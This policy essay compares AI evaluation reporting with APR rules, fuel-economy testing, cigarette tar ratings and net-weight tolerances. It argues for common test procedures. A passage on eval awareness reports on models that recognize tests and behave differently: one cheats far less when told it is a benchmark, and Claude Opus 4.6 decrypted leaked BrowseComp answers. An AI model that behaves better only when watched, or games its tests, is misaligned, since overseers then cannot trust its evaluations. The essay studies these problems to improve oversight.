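In the 1940s the foundation had much the same argument with commercial banks. The American Bankers Association called the all-inclusive monthly rate "deceptive" because it did not give the borrower the cost in dollars, and another banker complained, with some justification, that the public took 3 percent a month to mean 3 percent a year. The president of Household Finance, a licensed lender, warned that if banks could hide their rates, competition would force everyone else to hide theirs. Retailers faced almost no rules before the Second World War, since the law did not treat a higher price for paying over time as interest. In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission made car dealers stop advertising a "six percent plan," but it had no power to make them use any particular rate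 instead.

By 1960 the campaign for a single method was weakening. The licensed lenders had split over it, the foundation had closed its lending division, and the banks and retailers had strong trade associations to defend their own methods of calculation.

Douglas's opponents in Congress mostly accepted disclosure in dollars but objected to the annual rate. Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah, a former president of a national retailers' association, gave several experts the example of a customer who buys a $20 battery on credit, pays $2 extra and clears the debt in two months. They put the annual rate anywhere between 118.9 and 129.5 percent, and working it out reportedly took at least 25 minutes. Congress eventually required lenders to disclose both the dollar charge and the annual rate, and official rate tables let them look up the rate instead of calculating it.

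The objection about revolving accounts, such as store charge accounts, was harder to answer. A store that charged 1.5 percent a month would have to disclose 18 percent a year, but a Harvard Business School professor testified that the real rate could be higher or lower, depending on when the customer made payments and purchases. The Act nevertheless defined the annual rate as the period's charge divided by the balance on which the lender bases it, multiplied by the number of periods in a year. Stores that calculate the balance differently can still charge different amounts under the same APR, but a store that charges 1.5 percent a month can no longer choose whether to quote 1.5 percent or 18 percent.

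### Candidates for a common AI measure

For AI, developers and researchers already publish four things that might do some of the APR's work.

| Measure | What the reader gets | Who sets the method |
|---|---|---|
| APR, for comparison | Yearly cost of credit as a percentage of what the borrower owes | Congress and federal regulators |
| Single benchmark score | Share of one set of tasks that the model gets right | The benchmark's author, though developers may vary it |
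| Composite index | A position on a scale built from many benchmarks | The index's publisher |
| Company threshold | A level such as "High" or "Critical" | Each developer |
| Reporting standard | Details of how a developer ran and scored each test | Outside researchers, whose advice developers may ignore |

#### Single benchmark scores

The percentage a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, is hard to use as a label because one benchmark can produce two quite different percentages. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case involving the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3 used a version where the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which built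 the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

The two scores of 59 suggest that the newer model was no better at virology, perhaps because scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling, but the other pair shows a clear improvement. OpenAI had broken no rule, since SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format. Even so, a reader who compared OpenAI's 59 with another developer's 44 would be making the same mistake as a borrower who compared an add-on rate with an APR.

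Benchmarks also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so no later model can score higher. The 1968 formula for the annual percentage rate still works on a loan made today. Developers can also tune a model to a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which companies tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark.

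#### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the kind of statistical model that exam boards use, which estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so it can compare AI models that have not taken all the same tests. The index is less affected when any one benchmark stops being informative, and anyone who only wants the most capable model could use it.

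An APR of 15 percent means roughly $15 a year for every $100 owed, but a capability index has no such everyday unit, so the water company can't tell from a score how many bills the model will get wrong. A general index may also hide differences that matter to a particular buyer, since a model can be strong at mathematics and weak at reading scanned invoices.

Measures that share a name may also use different scales. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report scores on hard benchmarks or on an aggregate such as Epoch's, "or alternatives to these that developers can run in-house." Anthropic revised its card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it in April 2026, to distinguish the company's internal version of the index from the public leaderboard. An in-house version may be sensible for tracking one company's models, but it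 is of little use to a customer comparing two companies.

#### Company thresholds

The capability thresholds in company safety frameworks serve as a rough warning, much as Douglas first imagined the annual rate would. The problem is that each company sets its own thresholds and can change them; their roughness matters less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, announced new versions of its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

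Outsiders can grade the frameworks that contain these thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores put companies on a common scale, but they measure the quality of the companies' plans, and a company with a high score may well have a more dangerous model than one with a low score.

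#### Reporting standards

Under STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, developers choose the test but should describe it in full. Version 1 has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. A report should include, for example, the exact model version, the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and how human experts did. Medicine has long had a similar checklist for reports of clinical trials.

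Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single test was documented as fully. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. On the virology test, Google gave margins of error but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores but not margins of error. Google's chart of six tests compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the chart showed Gemini beating the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

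None of the three reports gave a sample question, fully explained how testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. These reports are several model generations old, so current ones may be better. Even a perfect STREAM report would resemble a lender's full list of charges and payment dates more than an APR. An expert could use it to judge whether two scores are comparable, but an ordinary buyer could not.

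*Evaluation Cards* (2026) tries to help readers by gathering scattered results on language models into one format. It uses only what developers and testers have published, so it cannot supply a margin of error that they left out.

### Two system cards on the same risk

Two cards from September 2026, one for GPT-6 Astra and the other for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, show how far voluntary reporting has come. Both companies treat hacking as a major risk and use some of the same tests. Anthropic's card lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Android Central reports that Astra scored 100 percent and 42.4 percent on them, respectively. Readers can therefore compare some results for the same risk, provided the companies ran the tests under similar conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that differences in computing power, number of attempts and tools make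 such comparisons unreliable.

The companies' conclusions are harder to compare. OpenAI (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI applies this rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Anthropic describes its two models as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released, and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. These statements compare Anthropic's models with one another and do not show whether Mythos 5.1 would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition.

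Companies also rate biological risk on different scales. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats that model family as "High" in biological and chemical risk, while Anthropic uses thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. Without a rule for converting one scale into the other, readers learn only how each company judges its own model.

A common measure for AI also raises the question of whether to test models with their safeguards on or off, which resembles the question of which fees belong in the finance charge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two versions released in November are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Astra also went on sale with exploit-writing blocked. A hacking score with the safeguards off describes what someone who stole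 the model might do with it, while a score with them on describes what a customer has bought. A common measure would have to specify one or require both, as Truth in Lending requires both dollars and a percentage.

### Whether a standard can develop without a law

Some researchers think it is too early for any government to choose the measure. The AI Disclosures Project's *I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025) argues that disclosure standards "are not imposed; they evolve." Its main example is the internet, where simple protocols that engineers adopted by rough consensus beat an elaborate design that most governments backed. The project finds the same pattern in accounting, where companies kept their books by inconsistent rules in the 1920s, and generally accepted accounting principles began to develop only after the crash of 1929 showed investors the need for common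 rules. The project likens AI companies' reporting today to accounting before the crash, and recommends starting with a minimal set of disclosures and letting it grow.

The history of lending is a strong counterargument. Lenders had six decades to agree on a common measure, a respected foundation urging them to do it, and a workable method from the start, but by 1960 they were no closer to agreement. Engineers converge on a protocol because a computer that uses a different one cannot connect, but a lender with an unusual formula could still attract customers, and did better if the formula made the loan look cheap.

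AI developers gain from shared tests of coding or mathematics because a high score wins customers, which is probably why so many of the same benchmarks appear in their announcements. They gain much less from a shared measure of how often a model invents facts or helps someone make a weapon, so one would expect less agreement on such a measure without some pressure.

The accounting example does not really support leaving the matter to companies, either. The crash also led to the securities laws of 1933-34, so the common rules developed when companies already had a legal duty to report.

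The evolutionary argument is stronger on where measures come from. The annual rate predated Congress's 1968 law. The Sage Foundation had worked out an all-inclusive monthly rate half a century earlier, the FTC had devised an "equivalent annual rate" in 1939, and Massachusetts had passed its own truth-in-lending law without disrupting the credit market. Loans are also easier to measure than AI models. Two clerks who apply the same formula to the same loan contract will get the same APR, but measuring a model requires an experiment, and two laboratories testing the same model may get different results.

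No AI measure has had that kind of trial. If a legislature had written the virology test into law in early 2025, it might have locked in the version on which o3 and o1 tied. It would have been safer to require developers to state the format, the number of questions and the expert score, which would have revealed the difference between 59 and 44 without the legislature having to choose one test. Those disclosures would give expert readers most of what they need, but they would not give the water company a single number for comparing systems.

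For ordinary buyers, the revolving account seems a more useful precedent than the simple loan. Congress knew that 18 percent would be wrong for many individual customers but prescribed the calculation anyway. A regulator could likewise prescribe a standard set of billing questions for customer-service models and require each seller to publish its error rate on them. Few companies' customers would ask exactly those questions, but a company choosing between two sellers could at least compare error rates calculated in the same way.

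## Test procedures behind fuel economy labels, cigarette ratings and AI evaluations

Unlike an APR, an error rate on standard billing questions would be a test result. American shoppers have used test results for decades. Carmakers test each new model in a laboratory to get the miles per gallon on its window sticker, and cigarette companies used to advertise the tar that a smoking machine drew from each brand. The yellow EnergyGuide labels on refrigerators and dishwashers also show results from tests that manufacturers run using Department of Energy procedures.

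Early mileage figures were too high, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) corrected them twice. Cigarette tar figures misled smokers so badly that the Federal Trade Commission stopped backing them in 2008.

### How a car gets its mileage rating

The car runs indoors on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels about as much as the road and air would, while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. The EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) describes the two patterns used for the original label. The city pattern dates from the mid-1960s and imitates a Los Angeles commute, with about 11 miles of stops, idling and gentle acceleration. The EPA developed the highway pattern in 1974 to represent rural and interstate driving, but its top speed is only 60 mph. Both tests take place at about 75°F with the air conditioning off. The acceleration is mild because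 dynamometers of the time could not handle more.

Cars got lower mileage on real roads than in the tests. The EPA (1984) found that by the early 1980s, the highway figures in advertisements overstated actual mileage outside cities by more than 20 percent on average. From the 1985 model year, makers had to multiply the city result by 0.9 and the highway result by 0.78, so a car that scored 30 mpg in the city test and 40 in the highway test was labeled 27 and 31. The White House budget office also wanted buyers to know how widely results varied, so the label added a range of about 15 percent either way, which covered roughly three quarters of drivers. For a 27 mpg city rating, the range was 22 to 32.

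The same two factors applied to every car, which made the labels more realistic but left the cars in the same order, as multiplying every score by 0.9 would. Some cars lost more than others in cold weather or at high speed, and the labels did not show this difference. Hybrids were the clearest case, because they recover less energy from hard braking than from the gentle stops in the test. By 2006, about 28 percent of driving took place above 60 mph, and only about 20 percent at temperatures between 70 and 80 degrees.

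In 2005, Congress told the EPA to account for real driving conditions in its fuel economy estimates. The agency added three tests that carmakers already ran to check emissions, and wrote formulas that weight all five tests according to how Americans drive.

| Test | What it represents | Average speed | Top speed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Urban stop-and-go driving | 21 mph | 58 mph | 75°F |
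| Highway | Rural driving | 48 mph | 60 mph | 75°F |
| High speed | Fast, aggressive driving | 48 mph | 80 mph | 75°F |
| Air conditioning | Driving in hot weather | 22 mph | 55 mph | 95°F |
| Cold | City driving in winter | 21 mph | 58 mph | 20°F |

A further deduction of 9.5 percent covers hills, wind, soft tires and other conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Starting with 2008 models, city ratings fell by about 12 percent on average and highway ratings by about 8 percent. The car in the example would drop to roughly 24 city and 29 highway. City ratings for hybrids fell by 20 to 30 percent.

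Some other organizations measured mileage on real roads, but the EPA kept its laboratory test. Drivers, traffic and weather vary between road tests, so nobody could fairly compare two cars or check a maker's result by repeating the test. The agency accepted that no test could predict every driver's mileage, and it promised to re-examine its method every few years. According to *The Fuel Economy Label* (1985), the 1984 rule took at least nine years of work even though it was uncontroversial.

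Even with a fixed test procedure, carmakers have reported inflated mileage. In 2012 an EPA audit found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the mileage of many cars by one to six mpg. According to the Justice Department's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, the companies ran many tests and allegedly used favorable results instead of the average. WardsAuto's *Hyundai/Kia to Pay $360 Million Penalty for 2012 MPG, Emissions Restatements* (2014) reports that Hyundai blamed a data-processing error and its reading of the rules for coastdown tests, which measure a car's resistance to motion. The companies corrected the ratings in November 2012 and repaid owners for the extra fuel. In 2014 they agreed to a $100 million Clean Air Act penalty over the greenhouse-gas figures they had certified for nearly 1.2 million vehicles. They also gave up emission credits worth an estimated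 $200 million or more.

### How a smoking machine rated cigarettes

In March 1966 the FTC told the major cigarette companies that they could state tar and nicotine figures without breaking the law on deception if they avoided health claims and based the figures on one laboratory procedure, the Cambridge Filter Method. The FTC never required the figures, as it pointed out in the Federal Register (2008), but its conditions gave the industry a single test. Most health officials then believed that less tar meant less lung cancer, so a uniform number looked like a useful guide.

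The machine used to rate cigarettes takes a 35-milliliter puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette burns down to a set length. Industry researchers had arbitrarily chosen these puff settings by 1936, when almost all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size, according to Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney (2001), in *Cigarette Design*. Average machine-measured tar, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Brands with 15 milligrams or less grew from 3.6 percent of the American market in 1970 to 44.8 percent in 1980, according to the National Cancer Institute (2020).

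Much of the drop came from tiny holes in the filter. When the machine draws on a ventilated cigarette, part of each puff is fresh air, so the filter pad that collects the tar catches less of it. A smoker can cancel this by taking a bigger puff. If a share *v* of the puff is air from the holes, the puff needed to get the original amount of smoke is

35 ÷ (1 − *v*) milliliters.

Smoke from Marlboro Lights was diluted with 23 percent air, so a smoker needed a puff of about 45 milliliters to make up for the dilution. Across 32 studies, smokers' puffs already averaged 43 milliliters, and they took one about every 34 seconds, so an ordinary smoker could make up for most of the dilution without trying. Carlton 100s had 83 percent air and would have required an impossible 206-milliliter puff, but smokers could take more puffs or block the ventilation holes. In two Philip Morris studies, with one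 smoker each, the smoker drew nearly 1,400 milliliters from a Carlton, almost five times the volume predicted from machine testing.

Cigarette makers had other ways to lower the score. The machine stops 3 millimeters short of the filter's paper overwrap, so a longer overwrap leaves more tobacco unburned in the test, though a person can still smoke it. Faster-burning paper removes the last puffs, which carry the most tar. In 1978, Creighton, an industry researcher, wrote of the "marketing opportunity" in a cigarette that would deliver less to a machine than to a smoker.

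The FTC had reason to doubt the test long before it acted. It helped prompt a scientific conference on the test in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997. Cigarette companies defended the old method, and health agencies asked for a wider review first. In November 2008 the Commission withdrew its guidance, concluding that the ratings were "confusing at best" and likely to mislead. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz added that tobacco companies had research from decades earlier showing that lower ratings did not mean less smoke, and had never presented it to the Commission.

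Three of the four big cigarette manufacturers suggested keeping the ratings and adding a disclaimer, such as "results may vary." The FTC rejected the idea without much explanation, but a comparison with cars suggests a reason. Car labels also warn that mileage will vary, and they work tolerably because a car that beats another in the laboratory usually beats it on the road. Low-rated cigarettes, however, led smokers to smoke them differently, which made up much of the difference that the label reported. Warning readers that a figure is imprecise doesn't make a misleading ranking useful.

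The histories of fuel economy labels and cigarette ratings suggest four conditions for a usable test label. Every seller has to use the same procedure. The test has to resemble ordinary use closely enough that a better score means a better product. Sellers must not be able to raise a score without improving the product. Someone has to compare scores with real use and revise the test when they diverge. The cigarette rating met only the first condition.

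### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

AI evaluations are hard to run consistently even with a common procedure. In a fuel economy test, the driver on the rollers only has to follow a speed pattern, but an AI tester has to decide how much effort to put into drawing out what the model can do. This work, called elicitation, includes choosing the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets.

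The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change its result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A developer could honestly report either 20 or 89 percent. In practice, the gain would be smaller because tries are seldom fully independent, since a model often fails for the same reason each time.

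Wording is harder to standardize, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested whether models can tell an evaluation from real use. An earlier benchmark had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their results on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the best combination of up to five for each model. The fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but made little difference for GPT-5.4. If a regulator prescribed one prompt for every model, the scores might therefore reflect how well the prompt suited each model.

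The EPA faced a milder version of this problem when it replaced its uniform adjustment with a calculation for each car. An AI procedure could similarly specify how to choose a prompt without specifying the prompt. Every tester would get the same list of candidate prompts, pick the one that works best on a small sample of questions, and score the model on the remaining questions.

The right amount of effort also depends on whether the reader is a regulator worried about misuse or a buyer like the water company. A label could give a figure for each reader, as the car label gives city and highway mileage.

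Something like smokers' compensation might also occur with AI. Suppose billing software gets 4 percent of bills wrong, and wary clerks catch three-quarters of the errors before the bills go out, so 1 percent of customers receive a wrong bill. If the company switches to software with a 2 percent error rate and stops checking because of the better score, 2 percent of customers receive one. Customers would be worse off even though the label was accurate. Testers could partly allow for this by also measuring errors after the usual human checks.

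### Leaked questions

Drivers get about the same mileage on the city fuel economy test whether or not they know it by heart, but a model that has seen a benchmark's answers can score well without having the skill the benchmark measures. Leaks can happen in training, since developers train models on huge quantities of web text that may include the questions, or during the test if the model can search the web.

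Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and the code site GitHub, where a model may come across them in its search results. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. The test requires web access, which also made cheating easier.

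If a model would answer a share *s* of a test's questions correctly without leaked answers, and it has the answers to a random share *c*, its score rises to *s* + *c*(1 − *s*). A score of 60 percent rises to 64 percent if a tenth of the answers leak and to 80 percent if half do. The same leak raises weak models' scores most, so it shrinks the differences that a buyer wants to see. The formula is little help to someone reading a system card, because outsiders rarely know *c*.

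The EPA publishes its driving patterns, so any carmaker can tune its cars to them. An AI regulator would do better to publish a test's specifications, such as the number of billing questions, their subjects and the languages customers use, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. Scores from different years might then not be comparable, unless testers ran some models on both the old and new questions.

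### Choosing the best of several runs

The government's complaint about Hyundai and Kia also applies to AI, because a model's score varies from run to run. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question on a 200-question benchmark correctly, its average score will be 70 percent, but the best of ten runs will be about 75 percent. A developer that reports only the best run can therefore make this model look better than a rival that averages 73 percent and whose developer reports the average.

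Developers can also test several versions and report the best score, as in the research that McCaslin and colleagues cited. The inflation can be larger in this case because versions differ by more than chance. The score is probably only a little too high if the developer sells the version that earned it, but if it sells another version, the label describes a product the buyer didn't get.

Hyundai's restatement, which Autoblog (2014) reproduced, lowered the combined rating of about a quarter of its 2011-13 vehicles by 1 or 2 mpg. An error of that size can decide which of two similar cars someone buys, and five points on a benchmark could easily decide which of two AI models they choose. The remedy is for developers to report the average, the number of runs and the version they tested, and for anyone who picks a winner on one set of questions to score it on another. Such a rule is easy to write,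 but checking whether a developer counted all its runs is much harder, which is why the EPA's power to repeat the test mattered so much in 2012.

### Models that recognize a test

Carmakers have long known which conditions the regulator would test, and the EPA found that they frequently designed emission controls around the city test and neglected other driving. In 2015 the agency accused Volkswagen of going further by using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model may also behave differently in a test, even if no one programmed it to.

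Models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to sort them. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These scores measure only an ability, however, and a model that recognizes a test when a researcher asks might never consider the question otherwise.

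Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line at the top of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the gap is large. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system, so its good record on obvious traps may be a poor guide to its everyday behavior.

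Related experiments give similar results. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, and found that a note that the prompt was designed to test their behavior greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that when researchers suppressed internal features linked to suspicion of fake content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

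OpenAI found the opposite gap. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests with the same models in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests gave the model a long task and checked how it responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle along the way. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted success rates substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other direction. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

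These findings may be compatible. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work, while one that correctly identifies a test of honesty behaves honestly. The note in *Value Leakage* and the line that peralice added both revealed that the model was being tested and hinted at the test's purpose. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, so the size of the problem probably varies considerably with the model and the task.

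Errors in different directions are worse for a label than a large but consistent error. The EPA could multiply city mileage by 0.9 because nearly every car did worse on the road than in the test, but no single factor could correct safety scores that are too high for one model and too low for another.

Developers report how often their models recognize tests. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little idea whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers would need that information to adjust the score. In another 2026 case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed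 to recognize the test, according to an Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

Hsu and Arnesen's method is closer to how the EPA discovered its own error, which was by comparing test results with real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. A disclosure law could require developers to publish that gap, at least for products with enough users to give a reliable figure. The tobacco companies had information about how people used their products, and the public would have benefited from seeing it decades earlier. AI developers similarly hold records of real use that outsiders mostly lack.

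This problem matters less for the water company than for someone worried about deception or sabotage. A model will probably add up a water bill in much the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Leaked questions and selectively reported favorable runs seem to be greater dangers when testing ordinary accuracy, and testers know how to limit both.

### Who could write the procedure

The FTC's experience with cigarettes shows the risk of assigning testing to the wrong agency. The FTC admitted that it lacked the scientific expertise to design or evaluate a smoking test, and for about a decade it had recommended that Congress consider transferring cigarette testing to one of the government's science-based health agencies. The division of work is more sensible for appliance labels, where the Department of Energy writes the tests and the FTC regulates the labels.

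The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, is the obvious candidate for the scientific role for AI in the United States, and it already tests models. Anzen Research, which audits AI models, reports that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 around the release of its weights in July 2026. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, compared with 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A common test run by a government laboratory is a useful start. But the two models may have had different tools and numbers of attempts, and assessing one model does not oblige other developers to follow the same procedure.

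Researchers at the British institute also worked on EvalDetectBench, which accepts any evaluation built for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. Shared software lets one laboratory rerun another's test under the same settings, which the EPA considered essential for mileage tests, but the software does not determine which questions a test should include.

European law comes closer to requiring a standard test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art," and the AI Office enforces this requirement. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for the accuracy of high-risk systems. Neither article specifies a test, and the code of practice lets providers choose their evaluations.

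Technical standards could fill the gap for high-risk systems, but delays in writing those standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for them. If the Commission has to write common specifications instead, it could start with narrow products, such as software that sorts job applications, because testing their accuracy requires a single definition of "accuracy" more than new science.

Outside testers would need access to the models and to whatever test procedure emerges. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends standardizing that access, keeping models' written reasoning readable to humans, and strengthening safeguards after release, since tests before release may miss problems.

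New York is the American state best placed to prescribe a test procedure, but its new office is part of a financial regulator and would probably need a scientific partner to design the test, as the FTC did with cigarettes.

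## Net weight tolerances and the varying answers of a single model

An AI model that is given the same test twice will seldom get exactly the same score. Food packers have a similar problem, because no filling machine puts exactly a pound of flour into every one-pound bag. Federal regulations have allowed for that variation since 1914, and inspectors check it with a scale, a random sample and simple statistics.

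### What the packaging law requires

The U.S. Fair Packaging and Labeling Act requires labels to identify the product and its maker, packer or distributor, and to state the net quantity "separately and accurately." A label that states the number of servings must also give the size of each one.

The Act does not cover quality or require a price per ounce, so a shopper comparing a 13½-ounce box with a 15¾-ounce box still has to do the division. A few standard sizes would have made that easier. Before the Act passed, a Senate committee found potato chips on sale in 73 different weights under three pounds, but Congress left package sizes to the industry. If the Secretary of Commerce finds "undue proliferation" of sizes that makes it hard to compare value, the Secretary must ask packers to help develop a voluntary standard, according to the Act's text on govinfo. The FTC says regulators may write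 extra rules where necessary on a few other matters, such as "cents-off" promotions and slack fill, which is needless empty space in a package.

### Why a short package can be lawful

The Act requires an accurate weight and makes no allowance for variation. Older food laws allowed for it because Congress had concluded by 1913 that packers could not fill every package exactly and that some foods change weight on their own. Regulations under those laws permit "reasonable variations" caused by unavoidable deviations in good manufacturing practice or by moisture gained or lost during good distribution practice.

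The conflict between accuracy and variation reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jones v. Rath Packing* (1977). Jones, the director of weights and measures in Riverside County, California, ordered Rath's bacon and three millers' flour off sale because the average package weighed less than its label stated. California applied its rule at the time of sale and made no allowance for drying. Bacon dries noticeably, and a wax-board insert alone can absorb about 5/16 of an ounce. Rath aimed to overfill each one-pound package by 3/16 of an ounce and accepted packages within 5/16 of an ounce of that target, so some left the plant 1/8 of an ounce short. After the county began enforcing its rule, Rath raised the overfill to half an ounce for bacon on plastic inserts.

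The Court ruled against California on both products. For bacon, the federal meat law barred states from imposing different labeling requirements. The flour ruling depended on the purpose of the 1966 Act. Flour leaves the mill at 13 to 14 percent moisture, then gains water in air above 60 percent humidity and loses it in drier air. Two bags packed to the federal standard contain the same amount of actual flour, even if one has dried out on the shelf. Under California's rule, a national miller would have had to overfill its bags, while a local miller in a damp region would not. Shoppers comparing two bags with the same label would have been comparing different amounts of flour without knowing it.

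The tolerance for moisture therefore made labels more useful for comparing products, even though it made the printed weight less exact at sale. The Court also held that the 1966 Act left the older allowance in place, and it did not object to judging a lot by its average.

### How an inspector checks a lot

State and local inspectors follow NIST's *Handbook 133* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards institute. For most goods, an inspector works through four steps:

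1. Draw a random sample from the lot: 12 packages from a lot of 12 to 250, 24 from a lot of up to 3,200, or 48 from a larger one.
2. Subtract the weight of the packaging and record how far each package is above or below its label.
3. Fail the lot if any package falls short by more than a set limit, which NIST calls the maximum allowable variation. For most one-pound packages, the limit is 11/16 of an ounce, or 19.9 grams. In a sample of 48, one package may exceed it.
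4. Average the errors. If the average is below the label, fail the lot only if the shortfall is larger than chance could easily explain.

For the last step, NIST multiplies the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much the packages vary, by a factor that shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose 12 one-pound bags average 2 grams short, with a standard deviation of 5 grams. The factor for 12 bags is 0.635, so the allowance is about 3.2 grams and the lot passes. If 48 bags from a larger lot had the same average and standard deviation, the factor would be 0.290 and the allowance about 1.5 grams, so that lot would fail.

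These allowances are roughly two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average of the lot. A lot that meets its label has a 95 percent chance of passing, so the method usually favors the packer when a result is in doubt.

Inspectors need both the average and the individual limit. California's regulation gave the example of ten packages, nine of them short by one unit and the last over by nine. The average error is zero, but nine out of ten customers get less than they paid for.

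NIST also allows quicker audits, with smaller samples that need not be random, but only to decide where to look more closely. Inspectors cannot take enforcement action based on the results. A few embarrassing screenshots of a chatbot could be used in the same way, as a reason to test the product properly.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives a 90 percent probability to the correct total on a water bill and 10 percent to a wrong one, about one in ten customers who ask the same model the same question will get the wrong total. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely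 token, which makes answers more consistent but does not make them correct.

The wording of a question can change the answer too. "Why is my bill so high?" and "Explain the increase on my March bill" may mean the same thing to a customer, but the model receives different text and calculates different probabilities. The answer also depends on whatever comes with the question, such as the water company's instructions, earlier messages and any documents the software has looked up. The same question can therefore get a different answer at the end of a long conversation than at the beginning.

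Finally, companies sell one model with several settings. The most important is often reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this variation matters on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants that use different names, a different order or a slightly different picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

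The usual score is the chance that a model gets a question right on one try. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on one try but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure.

| Model | One try | All 16 answers correct |
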